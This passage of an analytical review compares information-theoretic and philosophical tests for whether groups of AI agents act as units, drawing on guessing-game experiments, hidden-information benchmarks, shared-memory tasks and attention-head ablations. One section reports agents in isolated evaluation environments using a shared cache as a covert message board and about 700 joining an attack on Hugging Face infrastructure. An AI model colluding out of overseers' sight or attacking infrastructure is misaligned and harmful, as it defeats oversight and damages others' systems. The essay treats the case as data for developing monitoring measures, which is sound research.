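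For trios, I₃ rose only in the theory-of-mind condition, where agents' behaviour became informative about the group's next error. G₃ was about zero in that condition, so trios added little or nothing to what the best pair provided. Riedl concludes that pairwise alignment made these groups stable, and suggests that agents aligned with the shared feedback instead of forming distinct bonds with one another. Riedl calls the resulting state robust but redundant. A search for synergistic groups of three or more could therefore miss the groups that Riedl describes as integrated and goal-directed.

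Riedl also used a regression to test whether agents differed persistently in how high they guessed or how quickly they changed their guesses. More groups showed such differences in the persona condition than in the plain one, and the theory-of-mind condition had the most. Neither the particular personas nor their diversity affected success. Persistent differences between agents are evidence of roles but not of synergy. If four agents always guess 8 and six always guess 7, they have divided the work perfectly, but their outputs never vary, so every information measure is zero.

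### Synergy, redundancy and success

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). More synergy was associated with better odds of success in groups that also had more redundancy. Riedl interprets this to mean that redundancy reflects a shared aim, synergy reflects complementary contributions, and a group needs both. This is plausible and resembles findings about human teams, but the evidence for it is thin.

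Games end when a group succeeds, so unsuccessful groups have more time to develop synergy. To make groups comparable, Riedl measured only the first ten rounds and adjusted statistically for the 23 per cent of groups that finished earlier. But the pairwise test then estimates the probabilities of 16 combinations from only nine round-to-round steps. Measured synergy and redundancy also rise together when agents follow their own habits, so the interaction between synergy and redundancy could partly reflect the strength of those habits.

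Riedl randomly assigned prompts but could not do the same for synergy. The evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The pairwise test was highly significant for all four when Riedl combined the groups with Fisher's method. The other tests gave mixed results:

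| Model | Success: plain, persona, theory of mind | Group-error test, combined p | I₃, combined p | G₃, combined p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 1.000 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 0.015 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 0.662 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | 0.0002 | 1.000 | < 0.001 |

Riedl concludes that the three more capable models show strong evidence of emergence on both main tests. However, Gemini's combined group-error result is not significant, though a separate test on the corrected scores is significant in two of the three conditions. The smallest model, Llama 8B, mostly failed the game even though at least 80 per cent of its groups in every condition had significant differences between agents, so distinct roles alone are not enough for a group to succeed.

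G₃, the information a trio adds beyond its best pair, was significant for three of the models. This suggests that trios sometimes matter, whereas GPT-4.1 relied on pairs. The Qwen3 result is hard to interpret because G₃ cannot exceed I₃, the total information the trio provides, and I₃ showed no effect for Qwen3.

Qwen3 also needed a different prompt. Its agents got stuck in long chains of reasoning, often because they could not explain why 8 was too low and 9 too high. Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once. This instruction creates the kind of habit that the pairwise measure can count as synergy, so it may explain part of Qwen3's pairwise results, which were by far the strongest.

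### The groups nobody searched for

Riedl decided in advance which ten agents formed each group, so the experiment could not show whether the measures would pick those ten out of a larger population, or whether some of the ten formed a smaller group. If three of the ten agents coordinated closely and the rest did not, only 3 of the 45 pairs and 1 of the 120 trios would contain only those agents, and the medians would hardly change.

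Riedl had to score every pair and trio to compute the medians, so the same data could support a first search for overlapping groups. But the games are short, and such a search would need a correction for multiple testing. Riedl acknowledges that pairwise measures miss synergy among larger groups and that the results come from a single task.

A more informative experiment would run two games at once, mix the agents' records and test whether a search could separate the two groups. If some agents played both games, the experiment would also test whether the search could identify overlapping groups.

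### Problems that need pooled facts

Riedl's agents could not talk to one another, but many practical systems rely on conversation. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests whether agents that can talk combine what they know. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 decisions in which the facts all agents share favour a wrong answer. Each agent also holds private facts, and the right answer becomes clear only when the agents pool them.

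In one task, four agents choose between three destinations in an emergency. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do, so the information about the right choice is partly synergistic.

Across 15 models, agents gave the right answer 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion. Single agents that received all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. The best model in discussion, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people, who had a similar but smaller problem:

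| Correct answers on three tasks | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, with facts divided | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups also discuss shared facts much more than unique ones.

The agents could combine facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues forced every agent to disclose everything in the first round, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A lighter procedure also helped. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds of this, the agents voted, and accuracy on the same tasks was between 72.7 and 80 per cent for the three models tested.

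How Li and colleagues chose tasks affects the size of the gap. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the 65 tasks, and they kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed, before discussion, when given only some. But they did not select tasks by how well agents did after discussion, so the failure to pool facts is a real finding. Their claim that larger groups do worse is less secure. The gain from discussion fell from 34.8 percentage points with three agents to 0.6 with seven, but groups of different sizes faced different tasks, and the groups of seven had only five tasks.

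HiddenBench shows that a task can require synergy without the agents achieving it. Li and colleagues did not calculate a synergy measure, and applying one to the agents' answers alone would not reveal whether the agents had pooled their facts. Agents give identical answers whether they quickly agree on the wrong destination or share everything and agree on the right one, so both cases look redundant. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to vary the private facts from run to run and measure how they jointly affect the group's answer.

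### Trained agents and interventions

Before language-model agents became common, researchers looked for coordination among reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn from rewards. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) applied a causality test from ecology to agents playing a predator-prey game and found no coordinated behaviour among those trained with a leading algorithm. In *Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the mutual information between an agent's internal representation of other agents' actions and the actions themselves rose during training, broadly in line with reward. This shows that agents learned to anticipate one another, but it does not demonstrate synergy.

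*MACIE* (2025) defines synergy through performance instead of information. It replaces two agents with a simple baseline policy and measures how much the team's result falls. The pair has positive synergy if the fall is greater than the sum of the two agents' individual contributions. This method is closer to the disruption experiments that would help confirm groups in the brain, because it changes the agents instead of only observing them. But it needs a team score and control over the agents, and it tests only pairs.

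### Newer models with a shared memory

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Riedl's experiment with newer models. The closest recent work, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a different task. Four agents each received a short arithmetic problem and access to a store for saving results. The prompts described the store as each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four shared it.

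Two of the four agents needed information from each other to solve their problems. In one run, the first had to find the digit sum of 861298, which is 34, and the second had to find the digit sum of 659838, which is 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's six-digit number. The remaining two agents had problems they could solve alone.

Abrahamsson and colleagues built the experiment twice, with a second researcher working from a written description. Both agents in the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other when they had a shared store. The pair never succeeded when each agent had a private store that looked the same. Cutting a suspected link in this way, as Pérez-Reche recommends, gives much stronger evidence than a synergy score computed from a record.

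Coordination also depended on an ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". In both versions, at least one GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry in 50 of 50 runs with the instruction and in 1 of 50 without it. An analyst could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same group under different prompts.

Records of which agents read each other's data can also mislead. In the run described above, the two agents with separate problems both saved a result under the name "eighth_term", and the second agent's result overwrote the first's. The first agent then read 77 where it had saved 52, noted that the value was wrong and submitted 52. A count of data passing between agents would link these two, although neither helped the other.

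Abrahamsson and colleagues did not calculate synergy, but their design would suit a test of the measures because it contains a known pair and two known bystanders. The pair would be hard to find from final answers alone, because its members submit the same number when they succeed and so look redundant, like clones.

### Evidence from outside designed tasks

The same study describes a case of unplanned coordination. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI evaluation environments that should have been isolated from one another used a shared software cache as a message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and found that about 700 took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

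These figures count participants and do not measure synergy. Unlike brain recordings, however, they provide a partial standard for testing a measure. An analyst could apply the measure to the agents' actions and check whether it separates the 700 from the other 500.

Neither Riedl nor Abrahamsson and colleagues applied a synergy measure to logs of deployed agents, and their results are a poor guide to how such a measure would perform on those logs. Riedl's agents made the same kind of choice in every round, so each record was a simple series of numbers. Deployed agents may write code, call tools and send messages at irregular times. An analyst would have to decide which of these actions to record and how to divide them into rounds, and both decisions could change which groups look synergistic.

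## Whether a synergistic group acts as a unit

Even an exact value of the O-information cannot show whether agents act as a unit, because rivals can form a perfectly synergistic group and copies of one model that pursue the same goal can form a perfectly redundant one. Biologists, consciousness researchers and philosophers have proposed other tests, based on persistence, irreducible influence or shared goals. Closely matched opponents pass several of these tests, so distinguishing them from a team usually requires experiments on the agents as well as a record of what they do.

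### Rivals and copies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins agree, and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any pattern, so the safest strategy is to choose at random. The two choices and the result then obey the parity rule, so their O-information is −1 bit, the strongest synergy possible for three one-bit variables. If a referee agent announces the result, the players and referee form a synergistic group of three agents, even though the two players have opposing goals.

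Cooperating agents can produce the same record as the rivals. If one agent holds a secret bit, a second supplies a random key, and a third stores the encrypted secret, their bits form the same parity trio. Both groups must therefore get the same score on these measures.

Suppose ten copies of one model receive the same instructions, work toward one goal and make the same choice in every round. If the shared choice is 0 as often as 1, their O-information is +8 bits, the maximum for ten one-bit agents. People may disagree about whether the copies are one actor or ten actors with the same intention, but the score can't show which is right. Negative O-information is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for a group to act as a unit.

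Random play is an easy case for tests that look at behaviour over time, because nothing carries over between rounds. A harder case is a pair of rivals who each play the best reply to the other's last choice. The matcher copies that choice, and the other player does the opposite, so they cycle through all four combinations of heads and tails. The pair's current choices determine its next ones, but a player's current choice alone doesn't help predict that player's next choice.

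### Groups that predict their own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find living individuals without knowing what to expect. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. If S is the current state of a candidate group, S′ its next state and E the current state of everything else, they define three quantities:

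- organismal individuality, A* = I(S′;S)
- colonial individuality, A = I(S′;S|E)
- environmental determination, nC = I(S′;E|S)

Organisms should score high on the first measure. Microbial colonies, which depend on constant exchange with their surroundings, should score high on the second. The third is high for structures that their surroundings impose, such as vortices in a heated fluid. In terms of PID, A* is the group's unique information plus the information it shares with the environment, while A is the unique information plus the synergy between group and environment. Neither measure isolates synergy among the group's own members.

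The random rivals score zero because their past does not predict their future. The best-reply rivals score 2 bits as a pair and zero separately, which makes two opponents look like a strong individual.

If the ten copies' shared choice has a 10 per cent chance of changing each round, A* is 0.53 bits both for all ten and for any one of them. Two unrelated agents whose choices change at the same rate would score 1.06 bits together. Colonial individuality identifies the group better, because it is 0.53 bits for all ten copies and zero for any smaller set. The copies outside a smaller set predict its next choice as well as the set itself does.

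However, A* and A never fall as a group grows, so adding an unrelated agent with habits of its own to the copies would raise their score. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot find exact boundaries unless the analyst also penalizes size. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, or 1,022 for ten agents.

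Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, adjusted each group's organismal score for its number of members. In their simulated ecosystem, each species' success depends on the populations of the others, and mutant offspring start new species. Groups of five or six species had the highest adjusted scores at mutation rates up to 0.03, but single species did at 0.042 and 0.045. This is good evidence that groups can become more self-predicting than their members without any explicit group rule. But the scores are averages over 10,000 combinations of each size, so they indicate a typical group size without identifying particular groups. Dividing by size would also favor single copies over the group of copies, because the score would fall from 0.53 bits for one copy to 0.053 bits per member for ten.

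Krakauer and colleagues allow individuals to be nested, like cells within a body. Their formulas also score each candidate individual separately, so two groups that share one agent could both score well.

### Irreducible influence and the exclusion rule

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness, and its test for a single system relies on cause and effect. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from a table of transition probabilities, which records how likely each next state is after an experimenter sets the system to each possible state. They then calculate how strongly the current state s brings about a particular next state s′:

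p(s′|s) log₂ [p(s′|s) / p(s′)]

Here p(s′) is the average probability of s′ when every starting state is equally likely. A similar formula measures how strongly a past state accounts for the current one. The next step is to cut connections between parts of the system and calculate how much of each amount is lost. The integrated information, φ, is the smaller of the two losses under the cut that matters least.

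In random matching pennies, influence runs only from the choices to the result. Cutting the path from the result back to the choices loses no information, so φ is zero. Copies that never influence one another also have a φ of zero as a group, however closely they follow a common plan. The best-reply rivals have a positive φ, because cutting either player's influence on the other makes one of the next choices unpredictable, which loses 1 bit.

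Many overlapping sets can have a positive φ. The exclusion postulate counts the set with the highest value and rules out every other set that shares a member with it. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, a pair of units has a φ of 0.17, one of its members alone has 0.04, and the pair plus a third unit has 0.13, so only the pair qualifies. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) explains that the theory needs such a rule because separate conscious agents may integrate information with each other and would otherwise merge into one mind.

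If an agent belonged to two candidate groups, at most one of them could therefore be a unit under IIT. Albantakis and colleagues derive this rule from the claim that every experience is definite, with some contents and not others. That may be reasonable for experiences, but it gives no reason to think that an agent cannot take part in two joint actions. A person, for example, can sit on two committees. Applying the rule to AI agents would exclude many of the overlapping groups that a search for synergy is meant to find.

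The rule is also hard to check. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had previously proved that any system satisfies the exclusion postulate. The table of transition probabilities for just ten agents with one bit each must cover 1,024 starting states, and language-model agents also have long histories that affect what they do next.

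### Synergy about outcomes that matter

Researchers often use the causal-emergence score Ψ because the strictest test of causal emergence needs detailed statistics on every part of a system. As Riedl and Rosas describe it, a system passes that test if a signal V computed from the group gives information about the system's future X′ that no individual part of its current state X gives, written Un(V;X′|X) > 0.

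The best-reply rivals have a Ψ of +1 bit if the signal is which player wins. The winner alternates, so each result perfectly predicts the next, while neither player's choice alone gives any information about the next result. The test allows groups to overlap because one agent can contribute to several signals, but for the same reason it can't be used to determine where one group ends and another begins.

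In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that AI researchers use "synergy" for several things: interactions between parts of a model, gains from combining agents, and benefits of pairing people with AI. Without a common criterion, researchers cannot compare these claims or properly dispute them. Riedl and Rosas therefore required that any claim of synergy show synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. They conceded that theory does not settle which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use, so a claim holds only for the choices researchers make.

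They also rank evidence on a ladder with five rungs, and apply it to three cases:

| Rung | Inside language models | Groups in the guessing game | People working with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Synergy between pairs of components | Positive synergy scores | Improvement that other kinds of information cannot explain |
| Localise | Middle layers | Pairs of agents, and distinct roles | Hard questions, and questions the AI cannot solve |
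| Identify causally | Disabling components | Randomly assigned prompts | Random assignment |
| Control | Retraining selected components | The theory-of-mind prompt | Open |
| Predict | Conjectures | Conjecture | Conjecture |

In the third case, Riedl and Rosas apply the criterion without calculating synergy directly. They use an earlier study by Riedl and Weidmann, in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI. People went from a wrong answer to a right one on 17 to 19 per cent of the easiest questions and 31 to 38 per cent of the hardest. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that neither the person's own knowledge, nor the AI's, nor what they shared can account for this, so they attribute it to synergy. But an AI that gets a question wrong may still supply a fact that the person lacked, which weakens the argument. Even if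 the argument succeeds, few people would conclude that a person and a chatbot have become a single actor.

So far, the top rung contains only predictions. For example, Riedl and Rosas expect that text which requires reasoning about other minds will increase synergy inside a model. No rung concerns a common aim, which is a larger gap. The best-reply rivals could in principle reach the top without one, because an analyst could detect their synergy, trace it to the pair, disrupt it by making one player choose at random, control it and predict its effects.

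Riedl and Rosas answer four objections. They argue that simpler measures are not enough because they confuse synergy with redundancy, and that information decomposition clarifies what each measure captures. They accept O-information as a practical alternative but consider the distinction between synergy and redundancy necessary whichever measure researchers use. They say that hypergraphs and other frameworks describe which parts interact, but not what kind of information an interaction provides about a target. They agree that language models, groups of agents and human–AI teams work differently, and leave it to experiments to show whether a common framework is useful. These are fair answers to objections about emergence, but they don't address rivals or copies.

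Matching pennies meets Riedl and Rosas's criterion even when both players choose at random. The result matters to both players, and an observer needs both choices to work out who won. This does not refute Riedl and Rosas, who present synergy as necessary but not sufficient. They could exclude the game by requiring an outcome that matters to the group as a whole, but an analyst would then need to know beforehand that the group has a task of its own.

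Riedl and Rosas accept that the copies fail the criterion. But they also distinguish "integration-as-oneness", which they identify with redundancy, from cooperation, which they identify with synergy. The copies may well be integrated in the first sense. A criterion for emergence can reasonably exclude them, but anyone who used it to conclude that a group is not a unit could miss a coordinated fleet of identical agents.

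### Shared goals

According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), by the philosopher Philip Pettit, a group agent must be organised to act flexibly as its goals require. Its members must intentionally, though not always voluntarily, accept the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, such as a voting procedure. This lets the group make and honour commitments.

Pettit illustrates the first condition with a robot whose goal is to set bottles upright, an example from his earlier work with Christian List. To count as an agent, the robot must register the size, shape, distance and direction of each bottle and adjust its movements so that the bottle ends up standing. A machine that repeated one fixed movement would not qualify, even if it happened to set a bottle upright.

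This account correctly treats the rivals as separate agents, because each player adjusts to its own advantage if someone changes the payoffs, and the pair has no goal of its own. If an obstacle blocks one of the copies and the others rearrange the work to reach the same goal, the copies behave like the robot. If each carries on with its instructions, they are more like ten machines with the same program.

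Pettit's account is harder to apply to the remaining conditions. An AI agent can follow a coordinator's messages, but it is unclear what would count as intentional acceptance, and a log of outputs may contain no commitments to test. A group with a shared goal and no spokesperson might still be worth monitoring, even if it does not meet Pettit's definition.

Under these conditions, an agent can belong to two groups, just as an employee can belong to a company and a trade union. The two groups may give the agent conflicting guidance, but that would not show that either group was unreal.

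| Account | Random rivals | Best-reply rivals | Ten copies without contact | An agent in two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-information | Synergistic | Synergistic | Redundant | Allowed |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Not an individual | An individual | Depends on the measure | Allowed |
| Causal emergence, using Ψ | Not emergent | Emergent | Inconclusive | Allowed |
| Integrated information theory | Reducible | Irreducible | Reducible | At most one group counts |
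| Group agency | No shared goal | No shared goal | Depends on how they adapt | Allowed |

### Changing the group

Observations alone may not reveal a mechanism, as Pérez-Reche notes, and the parity trio shows what an intervention adds. Suppose an analyst sets A's and B's bits by tossing coins and then measures the information they give about C:

| Source of the parity rule | Information about C before, in bits | After setting A and B, in bits |
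|---|---|---|
| C computes its bit from A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A computes its bit from B and C | 1 | 0 |
| A scheduling program gives all three their bits | 1 | 0 |

Setting B and C instead would distinguish the last two cases, because A would follow them only if it computed its own bit. Riedl and Rosas likewise distinguish synergy that an analyst observes from synergy that persists under an intervention.

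Interventions can also tell overlapping groups apart. In the five-agent example, the analyst can replace C's output with a coin toss and let the others respond. If E computes its bit from C and D, the group of C, D and E survives and the by-product group of A, B, D and E disappears. If E instead computes its bit from A, B and D, the opposite happens.

Neither finding the mechanism behind a group's synergy nor removing a member and measuring the damage shows that the group acts as a unit. A game of matching pennies stops when either player leaves, even though the players are opponents. Removing one of ten copies of an agent may have little effect, even though the copies could be acting as a unit.

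The other members' response to a disturbance is more informative. Suppose the analyst forces one agent to make the wrong choice for a single round. A random rival ignores the error, a best-reply rival exploits it, and copies without contact carry on as before. Team members that monitor one another should compensate and bring the joint result back toward the team's goal. The analyst needs a plausible goal to test and should repeat the experiment with different disturbances, since a fixed reaction could happen to look like compensation in a single test.

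*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) uses disturbances to separate identical copies. Exact copies contain the same information, so comparing their contents cannot tell them apart. But disturbing one changes its future and leaves the other's unchanged, which the paper treats as the mark of separate individuals. By this standard, ten copies with no contact would be ten individuals, even if they shared a plan. Someone who regards the shared plan as the actor would reject that conclusion. The experiment can show whether anything besides the plan connects the copies, but it cannot decide between the two views.

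A separate test is to replace one agent with a new instance that has the same role but no memory of earlier rounds. If the group soon returns to its goal, its organisation does not depend on that agent, much as a company survives changes of staff.

Cutting a channel between agents shows whether they rely on each other's information. Abrahamsson and colleagues did this by giving each of two agents a private store, and the pair stopped solving its problems. However, rivals that each play a best reply to the other's choices also need to see those choices, so this test shows that agents depend on each other but not that they share a purpose.

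Changing a shared prompt can reveal whether it is a common cause of the agents' coordination. If agents stay coordinated after receiving differently worded or partly conflicting instructions, the original wording was probably not the only thing that aligned them. But a new prompt may also change how the agents interact. Riedl assigned prompts at random. This supports the claim that prompts altered the groups' behaviour, but it does not show which of the resulting changes made a group act together.

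### Disabling attention heads

The most direct test of whether synergistic parts matter comes from inside language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words in a text. For one model, it instead studied specialised sub-networks called experts.

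They recorded how strongly each head responded to every word or word fragment in 100-token answers to prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing. They then applied integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads, counting information as synergy only if it was synergistic both before and after a time step. Each head's synergy score was the average over all the pairs that included it, and its redundancy score was calculated similarly. They ranked the heads by the difference between each head's synergy rank and its redundancy rank.

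Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The pattern was absent early in one model's training and emerged as training progressed. The researchers then tested its importance in three ways:

- **Removal:** They disabled heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic. In all four models, this changed the predicted next words more than disabling heads in random order.
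- **Noise:** They added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell more than when they disturbed redundant or randomly chosen heads, and disturbing redundant heads did the least damage.
- **Retraining:** They updated only half the heads of a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half improved accuracy more than updating the redundant half or a random half. With supervised training, the choice made no significant difference.

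These experiments show that the ranking identifies important components, which most studies of synergy have not done. It is less clear why the components matter. Synergistic heads are mainly in the middle layers, so their position could explain part of the damage. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would be a better test.

Another doubt is that the synergy score can be high for heads that don't interact. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study used minimum mutual information, which can count each head's information about its own future as synergy. If two heads never interact but each one's current activity gives 0.53 bits of information about its own next activity, the pair has 1.06 bits of persistent synergy, which is all the information the pair's current activity gives about its next activity. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how steady the heads are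 and how little they resemble one another.

The study's design is the part most useful for studying groups of agents. A researcher could rank agents by synergy in one set of runs, then use another set to separately disrupt the highest-ranked agents, the most redundant ones and a random selection of the same size. Comparing the effects would show whether the synergy measure predicts which agents matter to the result.

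Removing the highest-ranked agents would not show that they form a unit. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked heads one at a time, and an average over pairs does not identify which heads belong together. The heads also came from a single model whose training had already given them a common objective, whereas a researcher studying a population of agents would also have to establish that they share one. Agents may also notice that another agent is missing and take over its work, so a small drop in performance could mean either that the missing agent was irrelevant or that the group compensated well.
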